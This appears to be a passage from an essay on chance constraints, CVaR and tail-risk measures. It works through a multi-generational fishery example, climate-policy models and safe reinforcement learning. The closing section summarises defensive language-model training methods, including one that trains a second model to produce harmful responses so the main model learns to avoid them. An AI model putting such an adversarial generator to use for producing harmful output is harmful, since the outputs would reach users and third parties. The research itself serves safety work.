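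The figure of 2.33 depends on the shape of the bell curve, and in particular on its tail. A planner who knows only the mean and the standard deviation can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution that has them:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{stock}\le m-k\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^{2}} .$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a margin of

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}-1} .$$

For a limit of 1 per cent, this is the square root of 99, or about 9.95 standard deviations. The fishery would now have to aim for an average of 199,500 tonnes, nearly twice what the generation needs. The gap between the two margins widens quickly as the limit becomes stricter:

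| Permitted probability | Margin under a normal distribution | Margin under Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 standard deviations | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |

Barbosa and Löfberg consider Cantelli's margin much too conservative when the disturbances are normal. But no smaller margin is safe for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. The worst case for a 1 per cent limit is a stock that is a tenth of a standard deviation above its average 99 per cent of the time and 9.95 standard deviations below it the remaining 1 per cent. This resembles a fishery that does well for generations and then collapses. A designer who assumes a normal distribution because recent data look normal may leave out the event that the constraint was meant to limit.

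### Spending a risk budget

Once Boole's inequality has turned the joint limit into a sum, the planner can divide the permitted probability among the steps, which control theorists call risk allocation. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) built a planner on this idea and tested it on simulated flights of a small personal aircraft and on a spacecraft docking problem.

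In their flight example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts and see some scenery on the way, while avoiding a storm and a no-fly zone. The passenger can set a separate limit for each kind of failure, such as at most a 1 per cent chance of missing the scenery or the destination, and at most a 0.0001 per cent chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. An ordinary planner would choose the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the danger, where a small gust could push the aircraft in. The chance constraint makes the planner keep the route far enough away to stay within the passenger's limits.

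Earlier planners gave every step an equal share of the risk budget. Ono and colleagues found this needlessly cautious and let the planner choose the shares together with the route. Suppose the fishery has to protect two generations with a total risk of 2 per cent. The stock's standard deviation is 10,000 tonnes for the first generation and 40,000 tonnes for the second, because forecasts get worse with time. If errors are normal and each generation gets 1 per cent of risk, the two safety margins add up to about 116,300 tonnes. Giving the first generation 0.35 per cent and the second 1.65 per cent keeps the total risk at 2 per cent but reduces the margins to about 112,300 tonnes, so the fishery has to hold back about 4,000 tonnes less.

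This is efficient, but the second generation now bears nearly five times the risk of the first, only because its stock is harder to predict. The timing of the risk doesn't matter within a single aircraft flight, but each generation's share of the risk budget falls on different people, so efficiency alone can't determine how to divide it.

### Working backwards from the last period

Safety margins work best for simple systems whose errors add up in a regular way. A more direct method suits systems that an agent observes and corrects as it goes along. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2018) defines the maximal viability probability as the greatest probability with which any policy can keep a condition satisfied from now until the end. This probability is written q_t(x), where t is the current period and x is the state of the system, such as the size of the fish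 stock. A slightly simplified version of the calculation follows.

1. In the last period T, set q_T(x) to 1 if state x satisfies the condition and to 0 if it does not.
2. Go back one period. If state x violates the condition, set its value to 0, because the agent has already failed.
3. Otherwise, for each available action, average the next period's values over all the states to which the action might lead. Keep the action with the highest average and record that average as q_t(x).
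4. Repeat until the first period.

For every acceptable state x, step 3 is

$$q_t(x)=\max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[q_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\mid x_t=x,\ u\big] ,$$

where u is the action. The result at the starting state shows whether the chance constraint can be met at all. If q is at least 1 − ε, some policy satisfies the limit. If it is lower, none does. The method assumes that the random shocks in different periods are independent and that the agent knows their probabilities.

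Doyen and De Lara illustrate it with a system that must stay at −1, 0 or 1. In each period the controller has to move the system one step up or down. A random shock then moves it up one step with probability 1 per cent, down one step with probability 1 per cent, and otherwise leaves it in place. In the last period, q is 1 at all three positions. One period earlier, a system at either edge can step to the middle, where no shock can push it out, so q is still 1. A system in the middle has to step to an edge, where one of the two shocks would push it out, so q is 0.99. Two periods before the last, q is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.9902 at the edges and 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9899 in the middle.

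The middle is the most dangerous position, although it looks like the safest. Small risks build up here too. Doyen and De Lara report that a system starting in the middle has about a 67 per cent chance of lasting forty periods. This seems to be a slip, because 67 per cent corresponds to a 1 per cent danger in every period, and a system that must always move is in the middle only about every second period. The stated rules give about 82 per cent.

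### Three generations and a lottery

The recursion finds the safest policy and ignores benefit. A chance constraint asks for something else, namely the most beneficial policy whose risk is within the limit. Suppose that three generations use a fishery in turn, starting from a high stock. Each can fish boldly for a payoff of 3 or cautiously for a payoff of 1. After a collapse nobody receives anything. The stock changes as follows:

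| Stock now | Bold use | Cautious use |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low with probability 0.1, otherwise high | High |
| Low | Collapse with probability 0.2, otherwise low | High or low, 0.5 each |

If every generation fishes boldly, the stock after the first turn is low with probability 0.1. After the second turn, it is low with probability 0.17 and has collapsed with probability 0.02. The third turn adds 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.034 to the probability of collapse, for a total of 5.4 per cent. The first two generations each receive 3, and the third receives 3 unless the stock has already collapsed, so the expected total is 3 + 3 + 0.98 × 3 = 8.94.

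If the second generation is cautious whenever it finds a low stock, and everyone else fishes boldly, no collapse can happen before the third turn. The probability of a low stock then is 0.14, so the collapse probability is 0.14 × 0.2 = 2.8 per cent, and the expected total is 8.80. If the third generation is also cautious with a low stock, a collapse is impossible and the expected total is 8.52.

Bold fishing has the highest total partly because the sum stops after the third generation. Most of its collapse risk, 3.4 of the 5.4 percentage points, comes from the third generation's fishing, and that collapse would harm a fourth generation whose payoff isn't in the sum. The chance constraint includes this risk, so it protects people who live after the planner's sum ends.

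A 5 per cent limit rules out bold fishing throughout. The best policy without randomisation has a 2.8 per cent risk, which leaves 2.2 percentage points of permitted risk unused. A planner can use the remainder by choosing between policies at random. If it adopts the bold policy with a probability of about 85 per cent and the more cautious one with a probability of about 15 per cent, the overall probability of collapse is 5 per cent and the expected total is 8.92.

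Standard algorithms naturally lead to such lotteries. Tech Briefs describes a method by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata, developed for NASA, that assigns a penalty to failure and then plans backwards in the usual way. Let λ be the penalty for a collapse. If the stock is low in the second generation, fishing boldly in both remaining turns has an expected payoff of 5.4 and a collapse probability of 36 per cent, so its score is 5.4 − 0.36λ. Fishing cautiously and then boldly scores 4 − 0.1λ. The two scores are equal when λ is about 5.38. Just below this penalty the planner chooses the policy with a 5.4 per cent risk, and just above it the policy with a 2.8 per cent risk. No penalty makes it prefer a policy with a risk of exactly 5 per cent, but when the two scores are equal, it can mix the two policies.

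Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026), in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation with Provable Guarantees*, study this problem with a simulated warehouse robot that can drive through an area where people are working or take a detour. Their algorithm raises the penalty for contact after each trip that ends in contact and lowers it after each trip that does not. They point out that the best policy under a limit on contact is generally a mixture of policies, so the limit holds on average over time but not for every policy the robot tries.

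An average over thousands of trips describes what actually happened, and the warehouse's owners can check it in their accident records, but the fishery has only one history. The two policies differ only if the second generation finds a low stock, so the system would need to hold its lottery then. If the draw selects bold fishing, the third generation has a 20 per cent chance of inheriting a collapsed fishery, compared with zero if it selects caution. Two possible third generations could therefore face different risks because of a random number, even if their predecessors had the same stock and needs.

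A random draw between policies differs from the chance that decides whether a generation has good breeding years, because the system knows the result of the draw before it acts but does not know next year's weather. Charnes and colleagues treat the two alike, describing randomised rules as rules that respond to one more random quantity, drawn before the decision. But if the designers make the draw at the start, then 85 times out of 100 they will knowingly carry out a policy with a 5.4 per cent risk, which their limit forbids. The only argument for that policy is that the draw might have come out differently.

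The lottery here lets the planner use up permitted risk that would otherwise be left over. It doesn't settle a conflict between equal claims, which is what can make a lottery for a single dose of medicine fair. Designers can rule it out by requiring every policy the system might carry out to satisfy the limit. In this example, that lowers the expected total from 8.92 to 8.80, about 1.3 per cent, which seems a small loss for treating like cases alike. A drawback is that, under this rule, raising the limit from 5.3 to 5.4 per cent would nearly double the actual risk.

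### Climate plans with the probability built in

Climate economists have used chance constraints to plan for people who are not yet born. In *Efficient climate policies under technology and climate uncertainty*, Held, Kriegler and colleagues (2009) used MIND, a model of economic growth in which technologies can improve. The model's planner chooses how much to invest in fossil and renewable energy over time to maximise welfare, on the condition that global warming stays below 2 °C with a probability of at least 75 per cent. Held and colleagues treated four quantities as uncertain, including climate sensitivity (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) and how quickly the climate responds.

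Meeting the limit required drastic emission cuts and cost 0.8 per cent of gross world product, of which 0.3 percentage points came from accounting for uncertainty about technology and the speed of the climate's response. The cuts were deeper than they would have been if the planner had fixed climate sensitivity at 3.6 °C, the value it has a 75 per cent chance of not exceeding, and treated that as certain. This is presumably because warming also depends on other uncertain quantities, so caution about climate sensitivity alone does not guarantee a 75 per cent chance of meeting the limit. Held and colleagues also found that even stringent policies could not guarantee a very high probability of staying below 2 °C.

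Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, compared plans that account for the probability beforehand with plans that add uncertainty only afterwards. They joined DICE, a standard model of the economy and climate policy, to a compact model of the carbon cycle and climate. They then drew 600 equally probable versions of the Earth from the range of climate parameters that fit observations and larger models.

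Most earlier studies, they say, deal with uncertainty after the fact. In their version of this approach, the planner finds the best policy separately for each of the 600 Earths, as if it knew which one was real. These are clairvoyant rules in the sense of Charnes and colleagues, and no government could follow them. In the alternative approach, a single plan has to serve all 600 Earths, and the share of Earths on which warming ever exceeds the target may not be larger than a stated fraction:

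$$\frac{1}{600}\,\#\{\text{Earths whose peak warming exceeds the target}\}\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

The condition applies to the peak over the whole simulation, about five centuries, so it is a joint constraint over time. With ε at 5 per cent, at most 30 of the 600 Earths may miss the target. In the table, the rows for clairvoyant plans show the median over the 600 separate policies.

| Target and approach | Net-zero CO2 emissions | Carbon price in 2030, dollars per tonne | CO2 emitted before net zero, billion tonnes |
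|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, clairvoyant plans | 2114 | 104 | 1,870 |
| 2 °C, shared plan, ε = 50% | 2111 | 112 | 1,670 |
| 2 °C, shared plan, ε = 5% | 2059 | 241 | 680 |
| 1.5 °C, clairvoyant plans | 2117 | 241 | 930 |
| 1.5 °C, shared plan, ε = 50% | 2082 | 395 | 470 |

For the 2 °C target, the choice of ε, the permitted probability, matters much more than the choice of approach. Reducing ε from 50 to 5 per cent more than doubles the carbon price in 2030 and brings net zero forward by 52 years. For the 1.5 °C target, planning without clairvoyance brings net zero forward by 35 years even at ε = 50 per cent, and no plan meets the target at ε = 5 per cent. Gasser and colleagues caution that such findings depend heavily on DICE's simple assumptions about how fast emissions can fall and how much carbon dioxide people can remove from the air.

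The shared plans also continue to remove carbon dioxide long after most of the 600 Earths have stopped warming, because on a few Earths warming is slow and peaks late, and only continued removal keeps them below the target. A clairvoyant planner would continue removal only on those Earths, but the shared plan has to continue it on all of them because the model assumes that nobody ever finds out which Earth is real. Gasser and colleagues justify this assumption by the slow progress of climate science on the key parameters, but acknowledge that learning would change the later part of the plan.

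They repeated the exercise with other targets. To keep the thaw of frozen carbon below 30 per cent with 66 per cent probability, the carbon price in 2030 had to be 138 per cent higher than under the clairvoyant approach. For the speed of sea-level rise, the price increase was small despite the large uncertainty, because a society can slow the rise later. A chance constraint is therefore most expensive when the damage is permanent and poorly understood, and many of the worst harms to later generations are probably like this.

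### Training an agent under a 2 per cent limit

The climate planners had a model whose probabilities they could compute. An agent that learns by trial and error has to estimate its violation probability from its own attempts, which becomes harder as the limit gets stricter. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a training method for this case called Canary. They limit the value-at-risk of the total cost that an agent incurs during an attempt. With a threshold ℓ and a permitted probability of 2 per cent, this is the chance constraint

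$$\mathbb{P}(\text{total cost}>\ell)\le 0.02 .$$

The obvious approach is to record a 1 for each attempt that exceeds ℓ and a 0 for every other attempt, and to keep the average below 2 per cent. If the agent is doing well, about 98 attempts in 100 give the same zero, whether they came close to the threshold or stayed far below it. The estimate becomes very noisy just when the agent is nearly safe enough. Methods based on CVaR have a similar problem because they learn only from the worst few attempts. Canary estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost from all attempts and applies Cantelli's inequality. For a 2 per cent limit, the required margin is the square root of 49, so the agent has to satisfy

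$$\mu+7\sigma\le\ell .$$

Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run as fast as possible without using too much of its battery. In PointGoal, a robot moves towards a target past hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid and is penalized for each icy tile it steps on. They trained every method 30 times on each task and measured the probability of a violation during the second half of training.

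| Task | Method | Probability of violation | Training runs within the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | Counting violations | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | Counting violations | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
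| IcyLake | Counting violations | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CVaR limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

A standard learning method with no limit earned a reward of 1,321 on EcoAnt but exceeded the threshold in 69 per cent of attempts. Canary had the lowest violation probability on all three tasks, but this came with the lowest reward of the three methods in the table. On PointGoal, the CVaR method kept the same share of runs within the limit as Canary and earned a higher reward. On PointGoal and IcyLake, 13 per cent of Canary's training runs still ended up above the limit, and its mathematical guarantee does not account for errors in estimating the mean and variance.

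The experiment also tests whether costs follow a normal distribution. Canary never quite reached its target margin of seven standard deviations on EcoAnt and PointGoal, where the typical margins were 6.1 and 5.0. If costs were normally distributed, the chance of a violation would be roughly one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The agents actually exceeded the threshold in about 2 attempts per thousand on EcoAnt and 11 per thousand on PointGoal. A designer who assumed a normal distribution would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and thirty thousand on PointGoal.

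Canary's most serious limitation for the fishery is that it needs a cost that appears in most attempts. The robot uses some battery on every run, so even its safest runs give information about how close it is to the threshold. If a collapse were the only cost, almost every simulated history would have a cost of zero, and Canary would lose its advantage over counting violations. The designers would have to use a cost that also varies in ordinary years, such as how close the stock comes to its minimum.

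## What does a chance constraint miss, and what do tail-risk measures add?

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, whatever its size. Suppose the fishery's designers measure a loss by the number of people who fall below the decent minimum, and for now that no policy changes how many people there will be. Under policy X, 100 people fall below the minimum in 1 per cent of outcomes. Under policy Y, 100 people fall below it in 0.9 per cent of outcomes and 100,000 in another 0.1 per cent. Both policies satisfy a 1 per cent limit. If Y brings slightly more food to people alive now, a system under that limit chooses Y.

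The limit can even lead a system to make bad outcomes worse. An emergency grain store might reduce the 100,000 victims to 100, but it would cost money and leave the probability of a violation at 1 per cent. A system that maximises present benefit under a chance constraint would do without the store. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, accept chance constraints for events that either happen or don't, such as a robot hitting an obstacle, but consider them unsuitable when the possible harm ranges from mild to severe.

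A limit on expected loss would distinguish X from Y, since X has an expected loss of 1 person and Y of 100.9. But a steady harm and a rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss. Tail-risk measures avoid this problem because they depend only on the worst outcomes.

### From value-at-risk to the average of the tail

In symbols, the value-at-risk (VaR) defined earlier is

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min\{z:\ \mathbb{P}(L>z)\le\alpha\} .$$

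A limit on VaR is a chance constraint in another form, so it misses the same things. At a level of 0.5 per cent, the VaR is 100 for both X and Y. The 100,000 victims affect the VaR only at levels below 0.1 per cent.

The conditional value-at-risk averages the VaR over all levels from 0 to α. For policy Y and an α of 1 per cent, the VaR is 100,000 over the first tenth of that range and 100 over the other nine tenths. The two policies now look very different:

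$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1\%}(X)=100, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{1\%}(Y)=0.1\times 100{,}000+0.9\times 100=10{,}090 .$$

For smooth distributions, CVaR is exactly the average loss when the loss exceeds the VaR. This common description can be wrong when many outcomes share the same loss. "Occasional dip", the fishery policy with a 4 per cent chance of a loss of 10, has a VaR of 0 at the 5 per cent level. Its CVaR, as calculated earlier, is 8, but its losses above 0 average 10, and its losses at or above 0 average 0.4.

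If losses follow a normal distribution, CVaR adds little. At the 1 per cent level, the VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the CVaR 2.67. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, note that for normally distributed portfolios it makes no difference whether an investor works with CVaR, VaR or the variance. CVaR matters more when the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's, or when designers suspect that their model underestimates the tail.

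### A formula that locates the tail

The definition of CVaR looks awkward to use, because the planner seems to need the VaR first, and the VaR changes with every change of plan. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem with a technique that calculates the VaR and optimises the CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min_{z}\ \Big\{\,z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-z,\,0)\big]\Big\} .$$

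Suppose a region stores emergency food for z people at a price of 1 per person. If more than z people need it, the region must buy the rest in a hurry at 1/α per person, which is 100 when α is 1 per cent. The formula gives the lowest expected bill. Storing food for one more person costs 1 and saves 100 with probability P(L > z), so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 1 per cent. The reserve that minimises the expected bill is therefore the VaR.

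With policy Y, a reserve for 100 people costs 100, and the expected emergency purchases cost 100 × 0.1% × 99,900 = 9,990. The total is 10,090, which equals the CVaR calculated earlier. A smaller reserve gives the same total, because the probability of needing any reserve is exactly 1 per cent. A reserve for 1,000 people raises the total to 10,900.

A planner can choose z and the policy together. If each possible loss is a convex function of the policy, meaning that the loss from a compromise between two policies is never greater than the average of their losses, the whole problem is convex too. Chance constraints usually don't preserve convexity in this way.

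The climate study with 600 equally probable Earths shows the difference. Under its chance constraint with ε at 5 per cent, the planner has to settle which 30 Earths may miss the temperature target, and there are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose them. A CVaR limit on peak warming would restrict the average over the 30 hottest Earths:

$$z+\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{600}\max(L_i-z,\,0)\ \le\ c .$$

The planner can replace each maximum with a new variable that must be at least L_i − z and at least 0. If the losses depend linearly on the plan, all the conditions are then linear, and computers can solve very large problems of this kind. Climate models are not linear, but the tail-risk limit itself still adds no yes-or-no choices.

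A CVaR limit also limits a probability. The VaR at level α is the smallest of the values that the CVaR averages, so the CVaR is never below it. It follows that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)\le c\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}(L>c)\le\alpha .$$

If the CVaR over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes is at most 500 people, the probability that more than 500 people fall below the minimum is at most 1 per cent. The reverse doesn't hold. Policy Y has only a 0.1 per cent chance of pushing more than 500 people below the minimum, yet its CVaR is 10,090. The CVaR limit also allows losses smaller than 500, so a policy that is certain to push 90 people below the minimum satisfies it.

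### What should a measure of risk do when risks combine?

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. Majumdar and Pavone explain the properties with an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that he can pay for any damage the robot does. The size of the deposit is the measured risk ρ.

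- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** If a robot also incurs a fixed cost of 10 in every outcome, the deposit rises by 10.
- **Positive homogeneity.** If every cost doubles, the deposit doubles.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together must not exceed the sum of their separate deposits, so ρ(A + B) ≤ ρ(A) + ρ(B).

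CVaR has all four properties. VaR has the first three but can violate subadditivity. The two bays from the discussion of thresholds show how. Each bay has a 0.9 per cent chance of a collapse that would push 100 people below the minimum. At the 1 per cent level, the measures are as follows:

| Risk | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| One bay | 0 | 90 |
| Both bays, independent collapses | 100 | 100.8 |
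| Both bays, always collapsing together | 0 | 180 |

Pooling two independent risks raises the total VaR from 0 to 100, because the probability of at least one collapse is 1.8 per cent. The pooled CVaR is 100.8, well below the separate CVaRs' sum of 180. VaR is also lower for two bays that always collapse together than for two independent bays, although the joint collapse harms 200 people. A system with a strict VaR limit might therefore stock both bays with the same strain of fish, so that one disease would kill both stocks. When risks rise and fall together, the pooled CVaR equals the sum of the separate CVaRs, which is one of two further properties that Majumdar and Pavone require.

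Their other addition is law invariance, which requires two tasks with the same distribution of costs to have the same measured risk. This seems harmless for repair bills, but for harm to people it means the measure ignores who bears the risk unless the loss already accounts for it.

Subadditivity lets designers divide a CVaR limit safely. If each bay's CVaR is at most 50, their combined CVaR cannot exceed 100, however their losses are related. Separate VaR limits don't guarantee this, since each bay has a VaR of 0 and the two together can have a VaR of 100. But subadditivity doesn't remove the paradox in which two acts are permissible separately but not together. With a CVaR limit of 95, the system may open either bay but not both.

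According to Majumdar and Pavone, these ideas helped persuade the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk in its 2014 guidelines. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) is less categorical, and holds that VaR is still suitable for some tasks. But the theory was developed for financial losses. Before stating their other requirements, Majumdar and Pavone assume that every cost has a price, so that doubling the costs only changes the unit. Hunger has no obvious price, and a loss twice as large on some scale may be much more than twice as bad.

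### Trading inside the tail

CVaR is the ordinary average of outcomes in the worst share α of cases. With α at 1 per cent, CVaR is 10,000 both for a 1 per cent chance that 10,000 people fall below the minimum and for a 0.1 per cent chance that 100,000 people do. A system under a CVaR limit can therefore offset the risk of a rare catastrophe by making smaller disasters less frequent. In a region of 100,000 people, the catastrophe would leave no town able to help its neighbours, and many people would think it more than ten times as bad as the smaller disaster.

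Designers could count 100,000 victims as a million, but someone would have to justify the extra weight. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping the costs in an expected-cost objective can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. Reducing α to 0.1 per cent is simpler and gives the two policies CVaRs of 10,000 and 100,000. But the same trading can still happen within the smaller tail, and the designers would have to estimate much rarer events.

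All this seems to conflict with the view that falling below a decent minimum is not tradable. Suppose that the loss is 1 whenever anybody falls below the minimum and 0 otherwise. With p for the probability of a violation,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(L)=\min\{p/\alpha,\ 1\} ,$$

so a CVaR limit c below 1 only requires that p be at most αc. That is a chance constraint again. Somebody who sees no moral difference between a small violation and a large one has nothing to gain from CVaR.

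Defenders of a minimum need not go that far. Strong sufficientarians refuse to trade anybody's minimum for other people's comfort, but they can still think it worse if 100,000 people go hungry than if 100 do. A loss that counts the people below the minimum fits this view because it excludes comfort above the minimum. With this loss, CVaR trades a larger number of victims in one outcome against a smaller number in another. Philosophers who refuse to add up different people's claims will object even to this, but everybody else seems to need some such comparison to explain why policy Y is worse than policy X.

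Counting the people who fall below the minimum ignores how far below it they fall. A generation at 98 per cent of the minimum counts the same as one with nothing. If the designers measure depth instead, they bring back the "steady drain" problem, in which a small but certain shortfall looked better than a small chance of a large one.

Which option has the lower CVaR often depends on this choice of scale. Suppose that a town of 100 people can take all its food from one bay or half from each of two, and that each bay again has an independent 0.9 per cent chance of collapse. If a half ration counts as half a loss, using both bays reduces the CVaR over the worst 1 per cent from 90 to 50.4. But half a ration may leave everyone below the minimum. Using both bays would then raise the probability of a violation from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent and break a 1 per cent chance constraint. If the designers measured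 loss by the number of people below the minimum, the CVaR would also rise, from 90 to 100.

### Combining the limits

Designers don't have to choose a single limit. They can set tiers, with a smaller permitted probability for a larger harm. The aircraft planner described earlier did something similar with its separate limits for missing the scenery and entering the storm. They can also combine a chance constraint with a CVaR limit. The table compares these designs using invented limits:

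- The chance constraint allows a 1 per cent probability that anybody falls below the minimum.
- The CVaR limit is 2,000 people over the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.
- The tiers allow a 1 per cent probability of any violation and a 0.01 per cent probability of one that affects more than 1,000 people.

| Policy: people below the minimum | Chance constraint | CVaR limit | Tiers | Chance constraint and CVaR limit |
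|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: 100 in 1% of outcomes | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Y: 100 in 0.9%, 100,000 in 0.1% | allowed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Constant harm: 90 for certain | forbidden | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Medium disaster: 1,500 in 1% | allowed | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Extreme disaster: 1,000,000 in 0.01% | allowed | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

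Tiers require designers to rank harms by severity but not to average them, so they suit people who distrust the scale CVaR uses to measure harm. Their weakness is that they treat all harms in the top tier alike, however large. This is less serious if the harm has a known maximum. For example, when no outcome can affect more than 100,000 people, the tiers in the table keep the CVaR at or below 1,990.

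The chance constraint and the CVaR limit each rule out the most obvious problems the other allows. The chance constraint excludes constant harm, and the CVaR limit excludes policy Y and the extreme disaster. Trade-offs within the tail are still possible, but only among policies that rarely cause any violation.

A single CVaR limit can do both jobs if the loss jumps at the minimum. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that every violation counts as a loss of at least m, with m larger than the limit c. A violation with probability p then adds at least pm/α to the average, so

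$$\mathbb{P}(V)\le\frac{\alpha c}{m} .$$

With the limits in the first fishery example, where α was 5 per cent and c was 10, a jump of 50 would keep the probability of a violation at or below 1 per cent, and "Steady drain" would no longer pass. But the size of the jump is a moral judgement that is part of the loss, and somebody reading only the CVaR limit would not see it. I expect separate limits would be easier for outsiders to check.

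Each added condition also reduces the benefit. Of the four original fishery policies, only "minimal catch" meets both the chance constraint and the CVaR limit. Its benefit is 10, compared with 40 for the best policy under the chance constraint alone and 60 under the CVaR limit alone. Combining conditions does not make a plan stable over time either, because the outcomes in the worst 1 per cent today may not be in it later.

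### What training for the tail has achieved

Researchers have trained simulated robots and language models to improve their worst outcomes, but only for short episodes and single responses. None of the three studies below measures effects over generations.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms that limit the average cost per episode. Their simulated robots had to reach targets or press buttons among hazards, with a cost budget of 25 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained robot 100 times and averaged the ten highest-cost episodes, which gives the CVaR over the worst 10 per cent. This average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

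Most of these robots were also unsafe on average. Tetteh and Fleming compared all five algorithms on only one task, where four exceeded the budget with average costs of 47 to 55. Constrained policy optimisation stayed within the budget with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and it accomplished little of the task.

Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of them in 38 training runs, including two that used the CVaR directly. As the penalties increased, the robots stopped doing their task before the tail cost came close to the budget. On the task they examined most closely, the tail cost stayed above roughly 130.

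The results were much better when robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method with a CVaR penalty, kept the tail within the budget in every training run on three of the four running tasks, and in four of five runs on the last. But Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with one on average cost on two of the tasks, and the robots still stayed within the budget. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the tail objective made the difference.

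Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control tail risk when episodes that are both safe and productive are common. On two running tasks, at least 99.5 per cent of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, with high rewards. On the button-pressing task, only 7 per cent were safe. They caution that all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. I think a fishery is more like the navigation tasks, because the catch comes from the same stock whose collapse is the danger.

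In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that takes α as an input, so users can choose its value when they run the model. An earlier method needed a separate model for each α. Liu and colleagues used the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula in training, with a small neural network to estimate the threshold z. They trained the model at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. Their main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

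The table gives the average safety scores of the worst 20 per cent and the worst 80 per cent of responses on a test of harmful answers. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
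| Separate model trained for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model almost matches the separately trained ones. Another language model, judging the responses on this test, chose those of the separate models in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons. Training for nearly the whole distribution left the worst fifth of responses much less safe. The model trained only for the worst 10 per cent did well in both columns, so there seems to be little need to adjust α on this test. But the score measures only harmlessness, and excessive caution would mostly make answers less helpful.

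Two features of this design limit its use for rare catastrophes. The smallest α in training was 0.1, so the model learned from the worst tenth of its responses, a far larger share than one in a million. The objective also computes a CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so many harmless prompts can offset a few that nearly always produce harmful answers. It is also hard to see why the user should choose α when the harm falls on third parties, such as future people.

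Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) consider rare failures in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. With billions of queries, even a one-in-a-million failure will happen often. Standard training lowers the probability of a bad response mainly when the model produces it, which happens less often as the model improves. CVaR training has a similar difficulty, because a simple version discards every response outside the tail.

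Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce responses that the main model might give and a reward model scores badly. It then trains the main model to make those responses less likely. In a toy experiment with one prompt and responses of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), they could calculate the total probability of a bad response exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then nearly stopped reducing it. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

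They then trained two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. Responses were limited to 20 tokens for the smaller model and 100 for the larger. RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of a very low score, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad responses were already rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten prompts. Because RePULSe has to sample from two models, it updated the main model half as many times as the other methods, and this disadvantage outweighed the benefit when training was far from complete. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the method works for frontier models, and note that the second model, which learns to be harmful, could be dangerous if somebody stole it.

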